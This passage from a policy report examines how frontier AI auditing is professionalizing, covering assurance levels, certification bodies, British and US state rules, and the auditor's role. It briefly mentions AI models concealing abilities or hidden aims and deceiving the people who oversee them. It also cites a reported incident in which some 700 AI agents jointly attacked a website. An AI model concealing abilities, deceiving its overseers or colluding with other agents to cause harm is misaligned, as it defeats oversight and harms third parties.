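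Hospitals that adopted the program early tended to tailor it to their own needs, whereas late adopters tended to take the standard version. Hospitals that stuck closely to the standard version gained less in efficiency but more in legitimacy. Contacts between hospitals at first helped them learn how to adapt the program, and later helped spread the standard version.

The hospital study comes closer than the study of cities to showing the trade-off that Meyer and Rowan described. It still can't prove that conformity caused the poorer results, since hospitals that joined late may have been worse run to begin with. Its measure of legitimacy also relied on the judgment of the hospitals' accrediting body, which was promoting quality programs at the time, so a good rating may have been partly a reward for having the expected program. This is a flaw in the measurement, and it is also a way that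 accreditation itself can go wrong.

### Telling copying from sensible borrowing

Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein's *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999) examined how other researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's article, and found that they focused mostly on mimetic pressure and much less on coercion. These researchers often inferred imitation because organizations had adopted something after others did, without ruling out coercion or professional norms. If five AI evaluators published nearly identical disclosure policies in the same year, they might have copied each other. But one developer's lawyers might instead have insisted on the wording, or the drafters might all have attended the same workshop.

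Pooled results from many studies support the mimetic effect more consistently than the coercive or normative effects, so Mizruchi and Fein's criticism does not rule it out. However, the results would also be consistent if researchers were measuring all three pressures together and labeling them imitation.

Imitation can also be sensible. A new organization can't test every practice itself, and an older industry may have spent decades finding out what works. Organizations that borrow sensibly can explain what problem a practice solved in the older industry and why they have the same problem. They leave out the parts that don't fit, and they study the older industry's failures as well as its successes. The best evidence of sensible borrowing is that the practice affects decisions. A rule on conflicts of interest should sometimes make an evaluator turn down work, and a bad finding should sometimes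 delay a model's release. If dropping the practice would change nothing, the organization probably copied it for appearance. The difference between sensible copying and copying for appearance is a matter of degree, and a program created for show can become useful over time, since the people hired to run it may take it seriously.

### What frontier AI auditing would borrow

AI evaluators look mainly to financial auditing. The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues gives the fullest account of what evaluators might borrow from it and from other industries. Its many authors include people from METR, Transluce, the frontier-model evaluator Apollo Research, and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They did not all endorse every claim, but their involvement suggests that these ideas are becoming normal in the field, which is how normative pressure begins.

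The paper borrows from financial auditing the idea that private firms can examine a company's secrets under agreed rules and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. It also borrows the distinction between error and fraud, and the practice of checking both specific claims and the internal controls that produced them. If a client withholds documents without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as auditing standards already provide. The paper treats the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

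Other fields offer lessons that accounting does not. People in aviation and nuclear engineering treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and learn from near misses. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computers, look for unexpected weaknesses instead of following a checklist. Food and product testing shows that checks are needed at several stages and that one scandal can hurt a whole industry. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years.

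Brundage and colleagues also depart from financial auditing where it fits badly. A company's accounts for last year stay the same, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards a week after the audit. They therefore want each conclusion to include the conditions on which it depends, and to lapse when those conditions change. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people about the risk. For example, an auditor might clear a public chatbot while the developer's staff use a more powerful version with fewer safeguards, or find the chatbot secure while the files containing the model are easy to steal.

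Most of this borrowing looks sensible, because the paper explains what each practice is for, changes what doesn't fit and takes failures seriously. Its evidence that the practices work in their original industries is uneven. It often recommends a safeguard because financial auditors use it, which is a reason to consider the safeguard but not evidence that it works. One exception is a rule that lead auditors sign their findings, which it supports with research showing that audits improved.

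### Four levels of assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they report that they saw nothing to suggest a serious misstatement. For reasonable assurance, they do more work and give a positive opinion. Brundage and colleagues adapt this approach into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The cost figures are loose estimates, and the last column shows what the group expected in January 2026.

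| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of a model from outside, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, detailed safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
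| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and staff, with authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

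The levels differ mainly in how much auditors must take on trust. Suppose a developer says its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack. At AAL-1, auditors would test the model for a few weeks and report that they found no evidence against the claim. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the developer's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and check whether staff followed the company's rules for releasing it.

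At AAL-3, auditors would follow training and releases as they happened, so they would probably notice a more dangerous version that the developer had not mentioned. At AAL-4, they would assume the developer might be trying to deceive them, and would check the computing hardware for signs of tampering. Accounting has no established equivalent. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from the verification of arms control treaties, and they suggest such audits might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

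They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but include it because it does provide more evidence than a company's own account. However, a developer audited at this level could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit, and few people would know that the auditors had largely taken its word for what they could not see. The scale guards against this only if the public learns to ask which level an audit met.

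### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, the American audit regulator created in 2002. The new body would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than a government agency and compete for experts. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect and accredit auditors. It could fine auditors who broke the rules or revoke their accreditation.

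Several provisions are meant to keep the body from serving those it oversees. Its funding would come from varied sources, and a significant part of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the body.

The proposal acknowledges that a regulator can produce empty compliance. If its standards are too rigid, auditors will tick boxes, and if they are too loose, developers will shop for a lenient auditor. The proposal suggests keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. It also suggests having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

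Repeating an audit tests the work itself, so it would be a good defense against decoupling, but accreditation can be a much weaker one. The paper suggests accrediting organizations on the basis of their credentialed staff and their systems for managing quality, and an evaluator could acquire both without getting any better at finding dangerous behavior. The history of civil service reform suggests that if governments required these credentials and systems, evaluators would adopt them quickly, whether they needed them or not. The PCAOB's own record is contested, so resembling it wouldn't guarantee good evaluation either.

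### Shared norms from government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, is a different source of similarity. It has no power to compel any evaluator. Nine countries and the European Union belong to it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In July 2026, it published its first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for third-party evaluators. The guidance builds on an earlier document from NIST, the American standards agency.

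The advice is that, before choosing a test, evaluators should write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that the test measures this, is neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and uses questions the models are unlikely to have seen during training. If another AI model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human judgments.

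If evaluators give every model the same instructions, they can compare the results fairly, but they may underestimate a model that responds better to different instructions. The network advises evaluators to always score every model the same way, and to decide how far to standardize the instructions based on the test's purpose. If evaluators adjust the instructions as they go, they should record each change and its effect.

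This is a fairly benign form of normative pressure. In its announcement of the guidance, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI says it hopes that agreement among expert institutes will make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance also gives reasons for most of its advice, so evaluators can tell when the advice doesn't apply. They are therefore less likely to copy it thoughtlessly than they would a bare list of requirements.

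Its narrow scope is a greater concern. It covers existing tests with automatic grading, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most questions about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to other publications. These are some of the hardest and most important parts of evaluating a frontier model. The network says it may address them later and has already promised more work on agents.

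In the meantime, new evaluators may concentrate on what the guidance covers. The network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can easily score. It also points them to two software packages that come with many public tests, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from a Singaporean foundation. An evaluator that uses them saves a great deal of work but inherits other people's choices about what to test. If many evaluators do the same, their results will agree partly because their tests miss the same things.

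### Does financial auditing need only new content?

Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI thinks the field is wasting effort on problems that accountants have already solved (*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, 2026). Brown points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. The standard sets out who is responsible for a claim, who checks it and who will rely on the result. It also requires the checker to be independent, competent and skeptical, and to judge the claim against suitable criteria.

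The last requirement would improve many claims about AI. An auditor could check a claim that a hiring system's selection rates for men and women differ by no more than a stated amount, if the parties agree on how to measure this, but could not check a claim that the system is fair. The standard calls criteria suitable when they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Accountants have established criteria for financial reports, but AI auditors usually have to develop their own for each job.

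Brown's main evidence comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based its audit rules on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. The large accountancy firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They had much more trouble judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any established criteria and each firm had to make up its own.

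Brown has a stake in the argument, because BABL sells certification to auditors and lobbied for the approach the Commission took. If the firms could audit the platforms' procedures but had no agreed way to judge their algorithms, the framework produced formal audits but left the main question largely open. Brown sees a similar danger in ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI within a company. A company can have excellent governance documents and still use a hiring model that discriminates, which is an example of the gap between formal structure and actual practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

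In *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, is more doubtful about how much the field can borrow from finance. Langenbucher studies gatekeepers, outsiders who can vouch for a company or refuse to. In theory, an auditor with many clients has more to lose from one scandal than to gain from one dishonest client. This fails if bad audits go unnoticed in the market, or if one client pays too large a share of the fees.

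Some legal scholars therefore want strict liability for financial gatekeepers, which would make them pay for losses even if they had been careful, usually up to a limit. Others would make gatekeepers pay only for negligence and rely on regulators for the rest. Langenbucher argues that strict liability would be wrong for AI gatekeepers. She contrasts the "rule-bound world" of finance with a field that is still in flux.

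Under strict liability, an auditor must pay whenever a conclusion proves wrong, so it needs to know what would count as wrong, and AI auditors often lack agreed criteria. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors have far less money than the developers they examine. If the possible losses are too large, auditors may refuse to work on the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. The lack of criteria also makes negligence hard to judge, because a court would have to decide what a careful auditor should have done. It is therefore a reason for caution about liability in general, not only strict liability.

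Langenbucher would rely more on disclosure and on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Gatekeepers would publish general information about their methods and standards and give each client a short certificate or score. They would need accreditation and have to meet independence rules like those for notified bodies, which check certain products before they can be sold in the European Union. Client companies would have something like an audit committee to help lawyers, managers and engineers understand one another.

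Brown and Langenbucher would both borrow from older fields, and both see a lack of settled rules for judging AI systems. Brown considers the borrowed structure sound but in need of better criteria, while Langenbucher's argument implies that some of the structure must also be different until such criteria exist.

How much AI auditors gain by copying financial auditors depends on why people trust financial audits. If people trust the method, AI auditors can adopt ISAE 3000 now and improve the criteria as they go. But accountants also face lawsuits, inspections and the loss of their licenses, and investors may trust them largely because of these threats. In that case, AI auditors who copy only the method, which is more visible, would leave out the main reason for that trust. The American case of McKesson & Robbins gives this view some support, since the company's auditors followed accepted practice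 and still missed its invented warehouses.

### Audits in name

The word "audit" is the easiest part of auditing to copy. In their review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026), Davis, Martin and Moon searched for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, or how the system works with its surroundings. They kept 58 of the 4,259 documents they screened, which gives some idea of how often people have copied the word without the rest of the practice.

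They compared these with audits in aviation, where three conditions apply. The auditor is independent and external, the audit follows a recognized standard, and the tests examine the whole system when the risk lies there. Most of the documents failed the first two conditions, but all met the third to some extent because the researchers had chosen them on that basis.

Nearly 75 percent of the audits used an internal approach, and most lacked an independent, external auditor. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor". Developers of the system took part in 46.6 percent of the audits. Fewer than 5 percent of the documents, or at most two, cited an established standard or certification, and Davis and colleagues don't say how many of those also had an independent auditor.

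Some auditors also measured less than they claimed. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, said they had audited AI systems for detecting skin cancer, but they measured only the models inside those systems. The 58 documents shared the name "audit" but did not agree on how to conduct one or what to assess, and the reviewers counted more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities that an audit might assess.

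This is weaker evidence of decoupling than it looks. About two-thirds of the documents propose a way to audit but don't report using it, so they describe no practice that could differ from the formal structure. The reviewers searched in November 2024, before much of the recent work on frontier models, and their search favored academic publications over the reports of commercial auditors. They accepted almost anything labeled an audit and left out the published standards of the main international bodies.

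Outsiders' limited access may explain the lack of independence better than any wish to deceive. Internal staff often did the auditing because only they could see the data, the model and the company's records. But readers who see the word "audit" will not know that an insider did the work unless the auditors disclose it in the report. Meyer and Rowan observed in 1977 that the right label can turn an activity into a valuable service.

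Aviation also shows that meeting the formal conditions is not enough. Its rules for independent checks were among the strictest in any industry when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Davis and colleagues, Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in responding to its errors. Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification, which let commercial pressure override safety concerns.

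## Do AI evaluators have credentials, codes of ethics and professional associations?

People who want to audit AI systems can take courses, sit exams and join an association, but anyone may sell an AI audit except where a handful of laws restrict it. Most credentials are therefore voluntary, and the value of each depends on what clients think of the body that issues it.

The field had fewer credentials, codes of ethics and professional associations in 2022, when Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early survey of it. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organizations that did algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. Among other things, they recommended formally evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them. Several organizations have since offered to do so.

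### The private credentials

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) was founded in late 2023. Its founders wanted it to provide resources, training and eventually certification standards, and hoped to influence the auditing policies that companies would have to follow, according to *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAAA now offers training and codes of conduct, and it supported Stanford University's *Stanford AI Auditing Conference* (2025), which met in Seville. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)*, describes it as the only global professional body for algorithmic auditors.

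Some of the IAAA's leading members sell audits or advice. Gemma Galdon-Clavell runs the consulting firm Eticas, and Shea Brown runs BABL AI. When a California committee considered a bill to enroll AI auditors in 2025, Brown testified as BABL's chief executive and also attended as the IAAA's representative, according to a notice on BABL's website (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). Accountants also lobbied for their own licensing laws, so this is a normal way for a profession to begin. But if the IAAA had to decide whether to expel a member over a bad audit, that member's competitors might make the decision.

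ForHumanity, an American charity, writes audit criteria with the help of volunteers and certifies people to use them. Its highest credential is ForHumanity Certified Auditor. Candidates must pass a series of exams and take a course, *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, which covers the charity's readings, certification scheme and audit manuals. Passing the course shows mainly that someone knows ForHumanity's approach. That is more useful to a client who wants an audit against ForHumanity's criteria than to one who wants to know whether the criteria are any good.

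The charity ForHumanity can discipline certified auditors and others who take part in its work. Certified auditors must accept its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, which covers sanctions by the ethics committee or board and the revocation of certificates. A separate *Code of Conduct* applies to everyone who takes part. Under it, the executive director or the board may exclude any person, who can appeal to whichever of the two did not make the decision.

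BABL AI audits hiring software and trains auditors. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) lists five courses, on machine learning, risk and impact assessment, governance, the statistics of testing for bias and accuracy, and auditing itself. Students who finish a course get a certificate of completion. For full professional certification, they must also complete a capstone project, pass an exam and follow a code of conduct. The project matters most because it is the only part that could show an examiner how a candidate handles a messy problem with no set answer.

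By contrast, ISACA, an international association of information technology auditors, introduced a credential in 2025 for people who already hold a recognized audit qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors. To earn the credential, called Advanced in AI Audit, they must pass an additional exam on AI governance, AI operations and the tools of auditing. ISACA also has a code of ethics and can investigate and discipline people who break it. It relies on the standing of an older occupation, much as James McKinsey relied on accounting. The exam suits experienced auditors who mostly need to learn about AI, while someone who has studied language models for years but never worked as an auditor would first need an audit qualification.

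Other credentials are less directly about auditing. The IAPP certifies people in AI governance, mostly those who manage it inside companies. The engineering association IEEE offers a certification in AI ethics to people with at least a year's experience using AI at work.

None of these credentials has become the normal way into the job. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, cited in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), found that assurance firms rely on training their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. The government also found it difficult to judge the quality of existing certificates, and noted that no organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued any of them. Losing a credential would probably not end a career either, since an auditor struck off by ForHumanity would lose a title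 but could still sell audits.

### Approving the firms that certify companies

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, including the competence of their audit teams. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for firms that certify management systems. UKAS has been developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO 42001 under the general standard, and had a pilot under way in 2025.

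This arrangement is stronger than a private certificate in one respect, because an outside body inspects the certification firm and can withdraw its accreditation, and clients can look the firm up. But the process doesn't necessarily include testing a model. UKAS checks the firm, the firm checks a company's procedures, and the procedures are supposed to make the company's AI safer.

A company can meet some requirements of ISO 42001 with hardly any effort or with an enormous amount, and an auditor records both as compliance. This worried people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Going pro?*. One of them, an AI auditor, complained that he or she "could build a Walmart between the two". A better-qualified certification firm will apply such requirements more consistently, but the public still can't tell from its certificate which companies did more than the minimum.

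### What practitioners want from certification

Groves and colleagues conducted their 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025, with people from audit firms, model evaluators, standards bodies and training schemes. The interviewees agreed that assurance requires three kinds of expertise. Technical knowledge, especially of statistics and data science, lets assessors test a system and interpret the results. They need knowledge of law and policy to turn a legal requirement into something an engineer can measure. Experience in risk management helps them decide which problems matter and recognize when they have stopped auditing a client and started helping it prepare for an audit.

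They also agreed that one person is unlikely to be deeply expert in all three, and that a team of specialists would do better than a group of generalists. This makes it hard to design a certificate for individuals, because an exam that covers a little of everything certifies generalists and doesn't test whether a statistician and a lawyer can work together. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend separate tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law. Professionals would add specialties over time and might have to recertify, as British toxicologists do every five years.

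The interviewees stopped agreeing when they moved from subjects to tasks. Methods for finding bias in older predictive systems, such as those that rank job applicants, are fairly well established. Methods for generative AI are much less so, partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. One practitioner thought that the evaluation methods for AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, a certificate in evaluating chatbots could leave a person largely unprepared to evaluate agents.

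Nearly all the interviewees wanted certification or accreditation, but they could not agree on who should provide it. Many suggested their own organization, and several did the same when asked who should write the standards. Larson's theory of the professions would predict this, since whoever controls the examination has considerable control over the market. The interviewees generally agreed, though, that a government or a national accreditation scheme should back the process, and one proposed UKAS. Two wanted regulators to punish people who broke professional norms.

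If no public authority steps in, those with money and existing clients are most likely to take the lead. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects large traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital to shape the field's practices, and argues that researchers should ask whose idea of auditing they mean when they use the word.

The interviewees also doubted that certification would improve the work. One, who had a stake in certification, admitted that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart. A client who can't judge an audit usually can't judge the auditor's certificate either. Experienced people may not bother to get certified, since their clients already trust them. If enough of them don't, the certificate could come to mark its holder as a novice. A general certificate might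 also make someone overconfident. For example, an auditor who has passed an exam on AI in general may approve a medical system without knowing enough medicine to notice its flaws.

The public may read too much into any certificate. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before going on sale.

Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and the study did not compare the work of certified and uncertified auditors. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees had different and possibly conflicting interests. The enthusiasm for certification is weak evidence because some of it came from sellers of certification. The doubts are more persuasive because several came from the same people.

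### Why Britain began with a code and a skills framework

The British government wanted the assurance industry to grow and improve. It valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting AI. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance and decided that none was ready.

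| Option | What someone would approve | Why the government held back |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | The scope of the profession was unclear, and too few courses existed to support it |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way of auditing for bias | Best practice was still emerging; certification was slow, expensive and hard to fit to custom work |
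| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Firms offered very different services, and few suitable standards existed |

The government worried that certifying a method could imply a consensus that did not exist, and that firms would find it harder to change a method once they had paid to have it certified. Experience in cybersecurity suggested that the cost would burden small firms most. Certification under one international scheme for security products took six months to a year on average, and many companies had decided against it because of the expense.

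The government preferred professionalization but thought it was too early to create a regulator for the occupation. A certification scheme needs a syllabus, and nobody could say which combination of skills an assurance professional should have. So the first tasks were to develop a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics. Certification or registration would come later, probably starting with auditors, whose work the government considered relatively mature.

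This order also makes sense for a reason the government did not spell out. A code of ethics depends much less on settled methods than an exam does. Evaluators who disagree about how to test an AI agent can still agree to disclose who paid them, to refuse work they cannot do, and to report results the client dislikes. The risk is that the field stops there, with a code but little training or technique behind it, like some of the newer occupations Wilensky studied.

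The government took nine months to set up the group that would do the work, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. BCS, the British professional body for information technology, leads the consortium, which began in June 2026 for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose Lara Groves led the study of practitioners. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, runs an advisory group of companies.

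The consortium has five areas of work. Two are the skills framework and the code. A third is mapping the information that assessors need from the companies they assess, because companies often withhold it to protect trade secrets or don't know what to provide. The other two are data standards and international recognition, and how the occupation might become a formally recognized profession.

A register of assurance professionals would bring business to some members of the consortium. BCS had called for one before the government published its roadmap, and says its recommendations feature throughout that document. BCS also earns money from members and offers a certificate in the ethical design of AI, and BSI sells algorithm audits. These organizations know more about professional standards than almost anyone else, which is a good reason to include them. But if the consortium proposes an expensive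 qualification that its own members provide, the government should ask what a cheaper one would leave out.

In September 2026 Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, argued for professionalization at a conference in Edinburgh. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that she compared AI assurance to medicine, law and engineering, where society learned "sometimes painfully" what happens when nobody tests expertise. She said that four out of five BCS members wanted recognized training or certification in ethics. That shows demand among people who have already joined a professional body, but not that certified people would do better work.

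In late 2026, *One year on* (2026), a meeting notice from the trade association techUK, described the consortium's code, skills framework and information map as under way, and listed the lack of a professional body among the sector's remaining problems. At the end of November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) still described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", and asked the government to support flexible routes to certification. The consortium's first year runs until about June 2027, so it was not late by its own timetable. But nearly 15 months after the roadmap appeared, clients in Britain still had no national code or register to consult.

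The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, had opened a Centre for AI Measurement to help make assurance claims comparable. The centre may do more for competence than the code of ethics will. Better ethics won't help two honest auditors who get different answers about the same system because they measured different things.

### Registers and the power to strike people off

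A voluntary code needs some way to show who has accepted it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for this. A register also lets the profession punish members by removing their names.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* that professional associations publish their membership criteria, vet applicants and keep an up-to-date public list of members. It says associations should also have procedures for complaints and whistleblowers, investigate alleged violations and remove members when appropriate. Overseeing bodies should regularly reassess members' skills, arrange peer review and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. They might also require members to carry professional indemnity insurance,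 once insurers offer it.

An association that has never disciplined anyone may have excellent members, or it may not be checking for misconduct. Publishing a few disciplinary outcomes would at least show the public that the association checks, which a certificate can't do, and would teach other auditors where the limits are.

The Partnership on AI suggests that associations consider standard terms in their membership agreements that give overseers access to client information. This is the least conspicuous proposal but may be the most important, because a disciplinary committee could do very little without that access. If a whistleblower says that an auditor left a dangerous result out of a report, the committee needs to see the test records, but the auditor has probably signed a contract with the developer that forbids sharing them. Clients would have to accept the overseers' access before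 the work began, and a developer with a choice of auditors might prefer one who belongs to no association.

The proposals go further than the British plan, which so far has promised a voluntary code and a process for registration, but they share its main weakness. Removal from a voluntary register harms an auditor only if clients check the register and care whether the auditor is on it. The threat of removal therefore depends on demand for registered auditors, which the register is itself supposed to create. Britain's cybersecurity profession faced a similar difficulty. Its council sets a common standard of competence for employers to use, and the government cites the council as a model.

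### Does a credential show competence when the methods are unsettled?

How much a certificate shows about an evaluator's skill depends on what the examiner can mark. An exam on bias in hiring software can ask a candidate to calculate how often a system selects men and women, explain what the figures leave out and say which law applies. Experts may dispute whether these are the best questions, but most of the answers are right or wrong, so a certificate based on such an exam is reasonable evidence that its holder can do a routine audit.

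An exam on frontier models is harder to write. If a candidate reports that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the examiner may have no better way to check. The candidate might have used a poor method, or the model might have hidden the ability. An exam could still test whether candidates know the current literature, but that changes within months. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said a certificate has to be general enough to survive changes in the field but also "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all".

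Frontier model testers have mostly worked without certificates. METR is known for its research on how long a task AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research for experiments on whether models will deceive the people who oversee them. Developers and officials take these organizations seriously largely because they have read their research. Certificates are more useful to the compliance auditors whom BABL and ISACA train. A company that needs its hiring software audited usually has no time to read papers and may never hire the same auditor again, so a certificate makes it easier to choose one.

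There are good reasons not to require credentials for AI testers yet. Published work reveals more about a tester's skill than a pass mark does, because other researchers can repeat the experiment and criticize it in detail. A required syllabus would favor the methods its writers learned a year or two earlier. Some of the most useful outside work also comes from people who don't consider themselves auditors. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society groups are vital to the oversight of AI in Europe. If access to models required an expensive credential, large firms could easily afford it, but a university team might not be able to.

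In her speech, Logan argued that AI needs a profession by pointing to an incident in July 2026 in which some 700 OpenAI agents joined forces to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Frontier testers are among the people who study this kind of behavior, but it is also the part of evaluation for which a useful exam would be hardest to write.

Research reputation has its own faults, though. Papers show only the work that testers chose to publish. Much of their work for developers is confidential, and a brilliant paper doesn't show whether its author softened a private report. Only specialists can assess the papers, and in a small field they may be the author's friends or former colleagues. Insurers and judges have to rely on those specialists, so reputation works much like a credential with unpublished criteria. New organizations suffer most from this, because a good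 but unknown team has no exam it can pass to prove itself.

Reputation also provides no procedure for complaints. If a respected tester suppressed a finding, colleagues might hear about it and think less of the tester, but nobody would be responsible for investigating. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an early argument for designing a system of outside audits, draws on other industries in which auditors were compromised because their clients selected, paid or employed them, though the auditors may have been skilled.

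The case against credentials is much stronger when they certify competence than when they govern conduct. The argument that the science is moving too fast doesn't apply to a rule against hiding results. Frontier testers could join a public register, disclose their funding and accept investigation of complaints without anyone deciding which tests are best. They would lose some privacy, though less than their clients would.

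Testing competence would take more invention. An examiner could train a model to conceal an ability or pursue a hidden aim, give it to several teams and record which of them found the problem. This would reward skill whatever method a team used, and an unknown group could beat a famous one. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and the examiners would need new models for each round, but the exercise would still be closer to a reliability race for cars than to a written test. Without such an exercise, the plan by Brundage and colleagues to accredit frontier auditors partly on their credentialed staff would have to rely on the certificates already for sale. A firm with many certificate holders could then qualify ahead of the people who invented the tests.

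## What legal standing have governments given AI auditors?

In 2026, Illinois and California gave AI auditors much more legal standing than they had at the start of the year. However, the certificates now on sale played little part in the laws American states passed that year. Illinois requires frontier developers to hire competent auditors but does not specify a qualification. California will ask auditors to list any certifications they hold but will not require them to have any.

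Illinois has required the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, which guarantees auditors customers. California's AB 1405 allows only people on a public register to perform certain audits. Its companion, SB 813, creates an official title, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors whose expertise the state recognizes. American accountants also gained an official title and clients who were legally required to hire them, but the requirement came 37 years after the title.

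| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A duty to hire an auditor every year | A registry, and a ban on unregistered "covered" audits | An official designation, the IVO |
| Whom it binds | Large frontier developers | Anyone who sells a covered audit | Only auditors who apply |
| Main date | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
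| Proof of skill | "Demonstrated competence", which the developer judges | None to register, but each audit team must have the skills it needs | The state considers an applicant's staff and methods |
| Payment by the client | Allowed, if it does not depend on the result | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, if it does not depend on the result |

### Illinois creates customers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require developers to hire an outside auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million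 in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Such a company must retain an auditor every year starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer chooses its own thresholds for treating a model as dangerous. A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass its audit if the plan covers every required topic and the developer follows it.

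An auditor who wants to go further could rely on one rule in the same section, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announces that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, an auditor could argue that checking compliance includes checking whether the company had good grounds for saying so.

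The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules and explain any material departures from them. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods they used and the information they saw. The lead auditor must sign the report, as Brundage and colleagues recommended.

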